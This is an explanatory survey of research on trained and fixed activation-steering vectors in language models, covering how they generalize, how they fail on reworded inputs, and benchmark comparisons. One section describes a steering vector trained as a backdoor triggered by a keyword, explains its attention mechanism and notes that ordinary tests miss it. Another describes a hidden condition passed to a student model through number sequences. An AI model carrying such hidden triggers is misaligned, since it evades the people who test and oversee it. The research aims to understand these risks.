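The training and test instructions for HyperSteer and FLAS come from different collections, but both consist of ordinary requests. The training and test data differed more for DSAS. Its gates were trained on sentences from one toxicity dataset and tested on prompts from another, which was designed to provoke toxic answers. The tests for side effects used Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, which were also absent from the control set. The gates therefore transferred to new sources, though the target behavior stayed the same.

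Zeng and colleagues tested Grft on two further question sets without retraining it. On one set, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 62.5% with contradictory passages and from 93.6% to 95.1% with correct passages. On the other set, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 63.0% with randomly chosen passages. These tests used new questions for the same task, and none of them added instructions against the steered behavior.

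Hsu and colleagues gave contextual linear activation steering a harder test by steering a model toward one task and then giving it the other ten. When they steered Llama-3.1-70B toward math, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 6 points with the learned coefficient and by 46 with a fixed one. But when they steered it toward refusing toxic requests, accuracy fell by 88 points with the learned coefficient and by 6 with the fixed one. The training answers all show the target behavior, so the loss never penalizes steering on prompts where the model shouldn't be steered.

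## What a trained steering vector has learned

Training adjusts a steering vector until the model gives the answers in the training set. A low loss shows that the vector produces those answers on those prompts, but not how it does so. A vector trained on sycophantic answers might strengthen the model's own representation of agreeing with the user, or it might produce the same answers in a way that works only on prompts like those in the training set. The answer-letter effects that Tan and colleagues found suggest that untrained vectors can pick up such shortcuts too, but gradient descent favors any change that lowers the loss, including a shortcut.

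### Many vectors fit the same training data

If a steering vector is short, the model's logits change almost linearly with it:

o(x, αv) ≈ o(x, 0) + α · J(x) · v

Here o(x, αv) is the vector of logits on prompt x when αv is added. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of changes in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. If v₀ is in the null space of J(x), meaning J(x) · v₀ = 0, adding v₀ to the steering vector does not change the logits.

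Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that outputs do not determine a unique steering vector, even for someone who can read and edit the activations at one layer. Infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same logits. The proof assumes that the model's layers are smooth enough for a linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes a nontrivial null space, meaning that some nonzero changes to the activations leave the logits unchanged.

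The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, which the proof largely passes over. A vector in the null space for one prompt may have a large effect on another, so the argument is most convincing for a limited set of prompts, such as a training set. Suppose each activation has two numbers and J(x) has a single row, for the logit difference between two answers. Prompts A and B are in the training set and C is new:

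| Prompt | J(x) | Effect of v = (2, 0) | Effect of w = (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| B | (2, 0) | +4 | +4 |
| C | (1, 1) | +2 | −1 |

The two vectors have the same loss on A and B, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. On C, v works as intended and w has the opposite effect.

A small training set leaves more room for such differences. To first order, the loss on a 50-token answer depends on the vector only through 50 log-probabilities, which leaves at least 4,046 of 4,096 dimensions unconstrained. Yet a single example can be enough to train a steering vector, according to Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), as cited in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). This is possible partly because gradient descent, if it starts from zero, changes the vector only in directions that affect the loss.

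Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their proof. They computed difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, then added a random vector at right angles to each. This barely changed how classifiers rated the resulting texts. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

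The logits changed much more. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. A vector in the null space would not have moved them. The random additions seem to have changed other things about the output while leaving the measured trait mostly unchanged. The experiments also did not test any trained vectors.

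### Vectors for unnamed cities and functions

Wang and colleagues trained vectors on tasks that test out-of-context reasoning, the ability to pick up a concept that the training examples never name. In one task, the examples give the distance and direction from "City 12345" to other cities, and the model must later name the city and answer questions about it. In another, the examples give the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model must later describe the function in words or code.

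They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA at a single layer. The trained matrices added nearly the same direction to the activations for any text, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then trained steering vectors directly, adding them only at the tokens of the codename. The vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the test questions for both tasks and a third task about risky and safe choices. This suggests that the vectors represent the intended concepts, since a shortcut for estimating distances would hardly help the model answer other questions about the city.

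Such a vector can also be built without training. If "City 12345" stands for London, the simple vector is the average activation at "London" minus the average at "City 12345". In early layers, this simple vector also did well on the test questions. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the simple ones, and a function's trained vector was no more similar to its own simple vector than to those of other functions. Five training runs for the same function, with only the random seed changed, also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

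Some of the difference between seeds may come from the random starting vectors. Wang and colleagues began with a random vector of length 1, and gradient descent doesn't change the components that have no effect on the loss. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* gives a clearer example from an image model. Two sets of vectors achieved nearly the same gain, though their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The first set started at zero. The second started at a precomputed average and still had a similarity of 0.97 with it after training. The change that training made to the second set had a similarity of 0.90 with the first set. Training had therefore changed both sets in almost the same way, and the low similarity between them came mostly from their starting points.

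### A hidden condition in a fixed vector

Wang and colleagues also trained a vector for a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The vector was meant to make the model choose risky options if the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the steered model followed the rule almost perfectly.

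A fixed vector can have a conditional effect because of attention. The model computes a query q from the current token and a key k from each earlier token, and the score q · k determines how much information it takes from that token. If W is the matrix that turns activations into queries, then, leaving normalization aside, adding v changes the score to

(q + W · v) · k = q · k + (W · v) · k

The second term depends on the key, so it also depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains ten ordinary tokens and a trigger, all with a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so the trigger receives 1/11 of the attention, or about 9%. If the vector raises only the trigger's score, to 5, the trigger receives about 94%. If the prompt has no trigger, the same vector leaves the weights unchanged.

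To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the unsteered model. The trigger stopped working when they did this at every layer. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

The vector did not give the model any broader knowledge of the rule. The steered model did worse than the original when asked whether it had a backdoor, and so did a model fine-tuned with LoRA. The vector in effect works as a gate, but it has no separate threshold or classifier that a developer could inspect, unlike the gates in CAST or DSAS. Tests on ordinary prompts would miss the risky behavior unless some contained the trigger.

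In a second example, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) used a fixed vector to make a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer in French when the prompt mentioned a female name. They then fine-tuned an unsteered copy only on number sequences that the steered model had written. The copy answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others, so steering had put information about both the condition and the language into the number sequences.

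### Failure on reworded inputs

In their main experiments, Dubiński and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on the teacher's output on unrelated topics. They examined whether a single steering vector could produce the same abilities, which directly tested how well a trained vector transfers.

The task was to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights. The model was given four integers between −50 and 50 and had to answer with four others. Because the weights are random, the model cannot have encountered this function before. Dubiński and colleagues trained the vector for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 48,000 examples and added it to the last token of the prompt. They used another 2,000 examples to choose its layer and training settings.

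They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The vector reached 0.39 both on the examples used to choose its settings and on 3,000 others, so it had not simply memorized its training set. They then changed the test inputs in two ways. In one version, they added 0.5 to every number and recalculated the correct answers. In the other, they kept the numbers but spelled them out as English words:

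| Test inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, as in training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Integers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Integers as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The linear formula predicts each output from the four numbers, so wording doesn't affect it. The steered model did worse than always guessing the average when the numbers were spelled out, even though the questions and correct answers were the same. What the vector had learned therefore depended on how the numbers were written.

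The student kept more of its ability than the vector did, but it was not trained on the task. It was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text without numbers. The teacher is a closer comparison, since Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned it on the task itself with 50,000 examples. Spelling out the numbers lowered the teacher's R² by 0.43 and the vector's by 0.52. Dependence on wording is therefore not unique to steering vectors, though the vector had much less ability to begin with.

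A second task was to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. Steering raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% on lists where the answer was between 0 and 10, the range covered by the training examples. On lists where the answer was between 11 and 15, the steered model got nothing right. The best student scored 59.8% on the first range and 11.1% on the second.

The vectors for cities and functions, by contrast, transferred to questions very different from their training examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that vectors transfer when the model already represents the concept and uses that representation in many contexts. Gemma already has a representation of London, for example, but no model has one of a random network. If this explanation is right, trained vectors would be more reliable for behaviors such as refusal than for new skills. However, the two studies used different models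 and tasks, and neither tested the explanation directly.

### What a large effect shows about the direction

Developers often compare a steering vector with random directions and take a larger effect as a sign that the vector represents the intended concept. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much this comparison shows. They computed a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other directions. A third were random, and another third were random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations varied most. The rest were CAA vectors recomputed after swapping the positive and negative texts in randomly chosen pairs.

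They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.1. The table groups the directions by cosine similarity with the CAA vector and compares their average effects on sycophancy with that of the CAA vector:

| Cosine similarity | Share of the CAA vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
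| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since reversing the vector reverses the effect. But a direction with a similarity of only 0.30 to the intended one has almost three quarters of the full effect, so a strong effect is weak evidence that a vector closely matches the intended direction. No random direction came close to a similarity of 0.30. The directions that reached it were built from the model's activations and may contain other useful components, so the table doesn't show that every vector at that angle would work. The table also covers only one behavior at one layer of one model.

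Testing what else a vector does reveals more about what it has learned. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct a user who is wrong and still agree with one who is right. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways, and in all four combinations the vector raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that it had made the model more contrary rather than more truthful.

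The exception was Qwen3-14B when the score compared complete answer choices. But when three people rated freely written answers, the vector had no reliable benefit in Qwen. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed both automatic tests, it raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Whether a vector appears to correct facts or merely oppose the user can therefore depend on how researchers score the output.

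The CAA vector was untrained, and training a vector for a large effect may add a further problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied this problem in *Whose Effect Is It?* with a related technique. They ran a model on two inputs and copied all or part of an activation from one run into the other. Copying the whole activation shows how much the information at that place normally contributes to the output. Copying only the part along a trained direction often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did.

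Suppose two inputs have activations that differ by Δ = (2, 0), and adding a vector v to an activation changes the logit difference by w · v, where w = (0, 2). Copying the whole activation from one input to the other has no effect, because w · Δ = 0. Copying only the part along the unit vector d = (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation by (d · Δ)d = (1, 1), which raises the logit difference by 2 because it changes the second coordinate, where the two inputs did not differ. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had described this combination of a difference that doesn't affect the output and a direction that is normally inactive.

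Across six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the trained direction had a significant positive effect, though mostly a small one, while the whole activation had none even when copied together with another part of the sentence. Most of the trained directions' extra effect disappeared when the training objective was changed to match the effect of the whole activation. Much of the extra effect also depended on changes in attention, as the backdoor vector's effect did.

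Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering vectors, so their numbers don't apply to BiPO or RePS. But the BiPO and RePS losses also favor larger effects, at least until the losses level off, and neither has a term that restricts the vector to pathways the model normally uses.

### When different vectors have the same effect

Low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two vectors work differently, because cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those that later layers ignore. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined which connections inside the model transmit the effect of steering. They compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: a difference-in-means vector, one trained with the language-modeling loss and one trained on preference pairs. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

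For each vector, Cheng and colleagues searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces at least 85% of the vector's effect when all other connections keep their unsteered values. About a tenth of the connections were enough for the difference-in-means vector. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. When the researchers steered with one vector but let only another vector's circuit respond, most of the effect remained. Random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

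These refusal vectors pointed in different directions but evidently worked in much the same way. They depended little on the kind of attention change that the backdoor vector needed, since keeping all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of refusal steering by only 8.83%.

Similarity between vectors can also be a poor guide to their effects. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector that resembled none of the others still transferred from one question set to another. In Qwen-3.5 9B, by contrast, the vectors had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no effect on behavior. Vectors can also perform similarly through different mechanisms, as *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports for reasoning vectors trained at different layers.

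To find out whether two vectors differ in a way that matters, researchers would have to compare them on prompts unlike the training ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a change to activations harmless if it has no effect on a given set of inputs, so a difference that is harmless on the training prompts may not be harmless on others. Cheng and colleagues' circuit swap has the same limitation, because they found and tested their circuits on the same two collections of harmful and ordinary requests.

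A stronger test would be to train several vectors from different seeds, then measure each one's effect on individual prompts that are reworded, contain possible triggers or call for the opposite behavior. If the vectors succeed and fail on the same prompts, and their circuits remain interchangeable on those prompts, the differences between them are probably irrelevant. If one vector backfires where another works, they have learned different things. Braun's comparison of seven untrained vectors suggests the vectors would differ, since their effects on individual inputs correlated weakly and sometimes negatively.

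## Learned and fixed methods under the same tests

Researchers mostly chose their own models, behaviors and steering strengths when testing the methods described so far, so a new method's lead over an older one may come partly from better tuning. SteerScope, the evaluation suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, applies 23 methods to the same models, concepts and prompts. Its results, published in October 2026, cover untrained vectors, trained vectors, LoReFT, PSR, HyperSteer and FLAS, with prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines.

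### How SteerScope scores a method

SteerScope tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 500 concepts of the kind AxBench uses. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair. As in AxBench, the overall score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

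AxBench picks a separate steering strength for each concept. SteerScope picks one strength per method, the one with the best average overall score across all concepts, and keeps it for the tests on new languages and smaller training sets. This is closer to what a developer who can't tune every vector would do, and it penalizes methods whose best strength differs between concepts. SteerScope chose the strength on its English test prompts, so its English results are slightly optimistic.

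SteerScope has 15 metrics. The concept rating measures efficacy. Eleven others measure side effects on relevance, fluency, compliance with precise instructions, general knowledge, math, language understanding, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three measure transfer to new languages and dependence on the training data.

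For each side effect, the team divides the deterioration by the range of the scale:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

For metrics where a lower score is better, the subtraction is reversed. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven values. Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale and math accuracy from 60% to 48%, and changes nothing else. The two values are 0.20 and 0.12, so the composite is 0.32 / 11, or about 0.03. Because averaging makes damage to a single ability look smaller, a composite of 0.12 is a considerable loss. It could mean all eleven metrics worsened by 12% of their range, or three worsened by 44% and the rest stayed the same.

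### Efficacy and side effects

The all-layer version of PSR (A-PSR), which trains gated vectors to imitate a prompt, was among the strongest methods. It raised the concept rating by 1.30 points in the 9B model and 1.20 points in the 2B model, with composite side effects of 0.12 and 0.11 respectively. Most methods with an adjustable strength had more side effects when they were more effective.

Every activation steering method that achieved a higher concept rating than prompting also had larger side effects. On 50 text concepts in the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20, while prompting raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. Prompting has no adjustable strength, so a developer who needs a stronger effect may still prefer steering.

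The comparison depends little on weighting the eleven metrics equally. SteerScope tested a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, this share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method that outperforms prompting.

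Trained interventions generally offered better trade-offs than untrained ones. SteerScope suggests this is because training gives a method feedback on the text the model produces, which averaging activations doesn't provide. Two exceptions fit this explanation. A linear classifier's direction and ODESteer, which moves activations along the gradient of a trained nonlinear function, both learn to tell activations apart rather than to produce answers. In the 9B model, they raised the overall score for English prompts by 0.21 and 0.04, compared with 0.35 for the untrained difference-in-means vector.

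### Transfer to four other languages

The team computed or trained each intervention on English answers and then tested it on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention compares the resulting gains:

retention = (average gain in the other four languages) / (gain in English)

A gain is the rise in overall score over the unsteered model in the same language, so a model's weaker Korean, for example, does not count against the steering method. In the 2B model, A-PSR gained 0.947 in English and 0.867 in the other languages, a retention ratio of 0.92 (0.867 / 0.947). The team leaves out this ratio if the English gain is below 0.1.

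In the table, SSV is a fixed vector trained with the language-modeling loss, and S-PSR is the single-layer version of PSR:

| Method | English gain, 2B | Retention, 2B | English gain, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| S-PSR | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
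| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| SSV | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | – |
| Difference-in-means | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

In the 2B model, every trained method except FLAS retained more of its effect than difference-in-means did. Making the edit depend on the input did not guarantee good transfer. HyperSteer computes a new vector for every prompt but retained no more of its effect than the fixed RePS vector, and FLAS retained the least.

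Most methods added the concept about as well in other languages as in English, but they reduced the quality of the answers more. HyperSteer raised the concept rating by about 0.8 in both English and the other languages. However, it lowered relevance by 0.34 in English and 0.72 in the other languages, and it lowered fluency by 0.16 and 0.45. FLAS was the main exception, because its concept gain fell from 1.06 in English to 0.47 in the other languages.

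The order changes in the 9B model, where difference-in-means retained 88% of its English gain, more than LoReFT, HyperSteer, RePS or FLAS. However, its English gain was smaller to begin with. In the other four languages it gained 0.30 on average, while RePS gained 0.67 despite its lower retention. The classifier direction had the highest retention, at 123%, but its English gain was only 0.21. High retention is therefore of little use unless the effect is also large.

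The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the two models. The single-layer methods all act at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. On AxBench, difference-in-means vectors and ReFT-r1 worked better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20. A-PSR and LoReFT also edit earlier layers, so a poor choice of layer would hurt them less.

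These tests also cover only one kind of change to the prompt. An instruction in Korean doesn't ask the model to avoid the concept, so the results can't show which methods still work when instructions oppose the steering.

### Separating training from a richer edit

SSV and difference-in-means both add a fixed vector at layer 20, so comparing them shows roughly what training adds. In the 2B model, training raised the English gain from 0.22 to 0.36 and retention from 0.46 to 0.57. The concept rating rose by 0.71 with SSV and by 0.31 with difference-in-means. But SSV also reduced relevance about twice as much, by 0.54 against 0.27, so part of its advantage came from steering more strongly.

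The comparison reverses in the 9B model. SSV lowered relevance by 0.70 and raised the concept rating by only 0.19, for an overall gain of 0.06. The training settings are the most likely cause, since new settings had greatly improved vectors trained with this loss on AxBench. SSV training in SteerScope used three passes over the data and the same learning rate for both models, whereas RePS training used 18 passes and a separate rate for each model.

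RePS is therefore a useful second comparison, because it also trains one fixed vector at layer 20. Its English gain was nearly three times that of difference-in-means in the 2B model and two and a half times in the 9B model. Training can greatly improve a fixed vector, but a poor training recipe can leave it worse than one computed by simple averaging.

LoReFT and SSV both train on sample answers with the language-modeling loss, but LoReFT makes a richer edit that depends on the input. It had a larger English gain than SSV in both models (0.88 against 0.36 in the smaller one) and retained more of that gain. In the 2B model, it lowered fluency by only 0.04, compared with 0.35 for SSV.

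Several other differences could explain LoReFT's lead:

- LoReFT edits four layers and SSV edits one.
- With rank 4 at four layers, LoReFT has about 32 times as many trained numbers.
- LoReFT changes only some of the prompt's tokens, while SSV changes nearly every token, including those the model writes.
- LoReFT trained for 24 passes over the data instead of three, and only on answers that contain the concept.

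The two versions of PSR show how much the number of layers can matter. They use the same training data and the same kind of gate, but A-PSR acts at every layer and S-PSR only at layer 20. In the 2B model, A-PSR's English gain was 0.95 and S-PSR's was 0.32. In the 9B model, where layer 20 is closer to the middle, the gap was much smaller, 1.18 to 0.93. LoReFT's advantage over SSV may come as much from its additional layers as from its dependence on the input.

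Among methods that steer only at layer 20, those that depend on the input had no consistent advantage. S-PSR uses a gate to vary the strength of its vector from token to token, while RePS uses a constant strength. In English, S-PSR gained about half as much as RePS in the smaller model and slightly more than RePS in the larger one. S-PSR retained more of its gain in other languages in both models, but the gate may not be the reason, because S-PSR learns to imitate a prompt and prompting also retained much of its gain. Heyman and Vandeputte changed only the gate, and Sun and colleagues changed only what the hypernetwork reads, so their experiments are better evidence that input dependence helps.

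### Fewer and different training examples

SteerScope measured sample efficiency by training each method on 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled answers per concept and dividing the gain by the gain from all 144. In the 9B model, HyperSteer and difference-in-means kept a relatively large share of their gain with few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. HyperSteer starts from a pretrained network and learns all concepts together, so examples for one concept may also help with others.

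The sample-sensitivity test used five sets of 24 answers per concept. In the 9B model, HyperSteer's average gain was 0.71, but LoRA's was 0.09 and FLAS's was 0.17. With all 144 answers, LoRA had gained 0.69 and FLAS 0.85 in the English half of the language test. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but both drops are large.

The five training sets also show how sensitive each method is to the choice of examples. The table gives the average gain in the 2B model and the standard deviation of the gain between training sets, averaged over concepts. The last column divides the second number by the first:

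| Method | Average gain | Standard deviation | Relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.12 | 19% |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.10 | 25% |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.09 | 37% |
| RePS | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| SSV | 0.07 | 0.06 | 92% |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.03 | 0.04 | 147% |

Relative to their gains, the strongest trained methods depended least on which examples they received. Difference-in-means had the lowest standard deviation of the methods, and A-PSR's was among the highest, but difference-in-means hardly steered at all with 24 examples. Its standard deviation was only slightly higher than the 0.03 for vectors made from randomly shuffled labels, which contain no information about the concept.

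The coefficient was also a handicap in these tests because the team had chosen it for the full training set, and a vector averaged over fewer examples may have a different length and need a different strength. When Braun drew 25 random subsets of each size, the vectors settled on a stable direction with fewer examples in datasets where steering worked well than in those where it worked badly. A developer will therefore probably need more data for behaviors that are harder to steer.

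### Stress tests at a fixed coefficient

Unlike SteerScope, which changes the language of a prompt, the benchmark *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tries to disrupt steering. It also fixes one coefficient in advance, then checks whether a method passes three tests, called gates. The method must produce the behavior on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities and keep its effect under stress.

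Ding and colleagues compared CAA with three other ways of finding a direction. Two of them, PCA and TopPC, use principal components of the activations. The third, a form of inference-time intervention (ITI), takes its direction from a trained linear classifier. The benchmark applies all four in the same way, by adding αv to the residual stream at one layer. It therefore covers only fixed additive vectors and can't show whether a gate, LoReFT or HyperSteer would do better.

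The six stress tests leave the question's meaning unchanged. They compute the vector from a tenth of the examples, tell the model that it is taking part in an evaluation, impose a rule that may conflict with the behavior, replace the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, a format that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Only CAA and ITI, steering toward refusal, went through all six. For each model and method, the table shows the probability of the target answer with steering, its increase over the unsteered model, the change in general accuracy in percentage points, and the lowest retention in any stress test:

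| Model and method | Target probability | Increase | General accuracy | Lowest retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 0.77 | 0.12 | +1.5 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 0.77 | 0.12 | −11.3 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | 0.75 | 0.08 | −6.0 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.04 | −1.8 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.03 | −7.3 | 0.75 |
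| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.16 | +0.3 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.64 | 0.22 | −5.3 | 0.72 |

None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, which requires a probability of at least 0.70 and an increase of at least 0.15, among other conditions. The Llama models started at about 0.66, so they had little room to improve, while Gemma improved enough but started low. Four combinations, all using CAA, passed the gate for general abilities, which allows a loss of up to 2 points. Only CAA in Gemma passed the stress gate, by retaining at least 0.80 in every test.

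These pass rates depend on thresholds that Ding and colleagues set by inspecting separate development data. The stress gate's formula is also weak because it divides the raw probability under stress by the raw probability without stress, and doesn't subtract the unsteered model's probability from either. With CAA, Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 under Base64 and failed, while Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and passed. Both ended near 0.5, the level of a random guess between two answers, and Gemma passed only because it had started lower. The models may also have been unable to read Base64, in which case the test is weak evidence about steering.

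The side effects are more informative. ITI and CAA controlled refusal about equally well in three of the four models, but ITI lowered general accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Ding and colleagues chose each coefficient only by how strongly it affected the target behavior, so a smaller coefficient might have reduced the damage. Averaged over eight behaviors, PCA lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a reading test by 20 points, while CAA lowered it by less than one.

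### How much accuracy contrastive steering costs

CAA's small losses in that benchmark came at a coefficient of 1. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj asked how strongly CAA can steer before it does more damage than a user would accept. The study covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, each steered in both directions, which makes 56 combinations.

For each combination, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the coefficient with the largest effect within a limit on lost accuracy. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. To qualify, a coefficient had to keep even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval within the limit. Raj then fixed the coefficient and repeated both measurements on new questions:

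| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Passed both tests on new questions | Share of those with a usable coefficient | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the strictest limit, 32 combinations had no coefficient that was both useful and safe. Of the other 24, 23 still steered the behavior on new questions, but only nine stayed within the limit. The average steering effect was almost the same on the questions used for selection (0.125) and the new ones (0.124), so lost accuracy was the main obstacle. However, each test had at most 1,500 questions, so the confidence intervals are wide compared with a limit of 1 point, and Raj notes that some failures may reflect this uncertainty rather than real damage.

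At the coefficients chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on three tests, accuracy on grade-school math still fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Because the math test had only 64 questions, the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations taken individually. Perplexity rose more with stronger steering (rank correlation 0.82).

Raj also had the models write free answers, which a judge model rated from 0 to 4 for the target behavior. Steering against sycophancy lowered its average rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering toward it raised the rating to 2.77. Steering against refusal lowered its rating from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered the rating slightly, to 2.51. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. The same vectors and coefficients had worked on multiple-choice questions,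 so success in that format doesn't ensure control over what a model writes.

The vectors also had weaker effects on new subjects. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The average moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. But among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one.

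### Missing results for individual inputs

SteerScope leaves out three of the main remedies: CAST, BiPO and mean-centring. Omitting CAST matters most for side effects, because SteerScope steers toward a concept such as online gambling even while the model solves math problems. A gate that kept steering off during those problems would avoid the side effects on them. Siu and colleagues found smaller side effects with gating, but no benchmark yet compares a CAST-style gate with LoReFT, PSR or HyperSteer under the same conditions.

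SteerScope and FaithSteer-BENCH also report averages, which can hide anti-steerable inputs. Finding these inputs requires testing each input individually, as Tan and colleagues did. No study found so far reports the share of anti-steerable inputs for a trained or gated method. Reducing that share was the improvement most needed from these methods, and it has not yet been demonstrated.

The closest result comes from *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026), which adapts the strength of steering without any training. The method compares a vector for the concept in the prompt with the steering vector, and their similarity sets the center and width of a bell curve. It then draws five candidate coefficients from this curve and checks how each one changes the logit difference.

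On ten datasets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as corrigibility, self-awareness and coordination with other AI systems, this method moved 65.7% to 77.6% of prompts in the intended direction. The average was 74%, compared with 49% for CAA. About a quarter of the prompts did not move as intended, even with an adapted strength.

The improvement may be smaller than these averages. Checking candidates against the logit difference requires knowing the target answer, which a user who wants free text doesn't have. The figures also appear to be the best of several steering vectors for each dataset. For one dataset on coordination, Becker and colleagues list 72.6% in their main comparison but 56.7% in a separate analysis of steering strength. CAA's 49% is also low compared with Braun's finding that about two thirds of inputs moved in the right direction.

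The closest evidence on trained vectors comes from math-like reasoning problems. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares CAA vectors, classifier directions and vectors optimized directly by training, counting how many of 512 test problems each setting improves and how many it makes worse. All three kinds of vector corrected some answers and spoiled others, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

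These counts show that a vector trained for the desired outcome can still have opposite effects on different problems. They don't measure the share of inputs that are anti-steerable, because a final answer changes only if steering pushes the model past a threshold.
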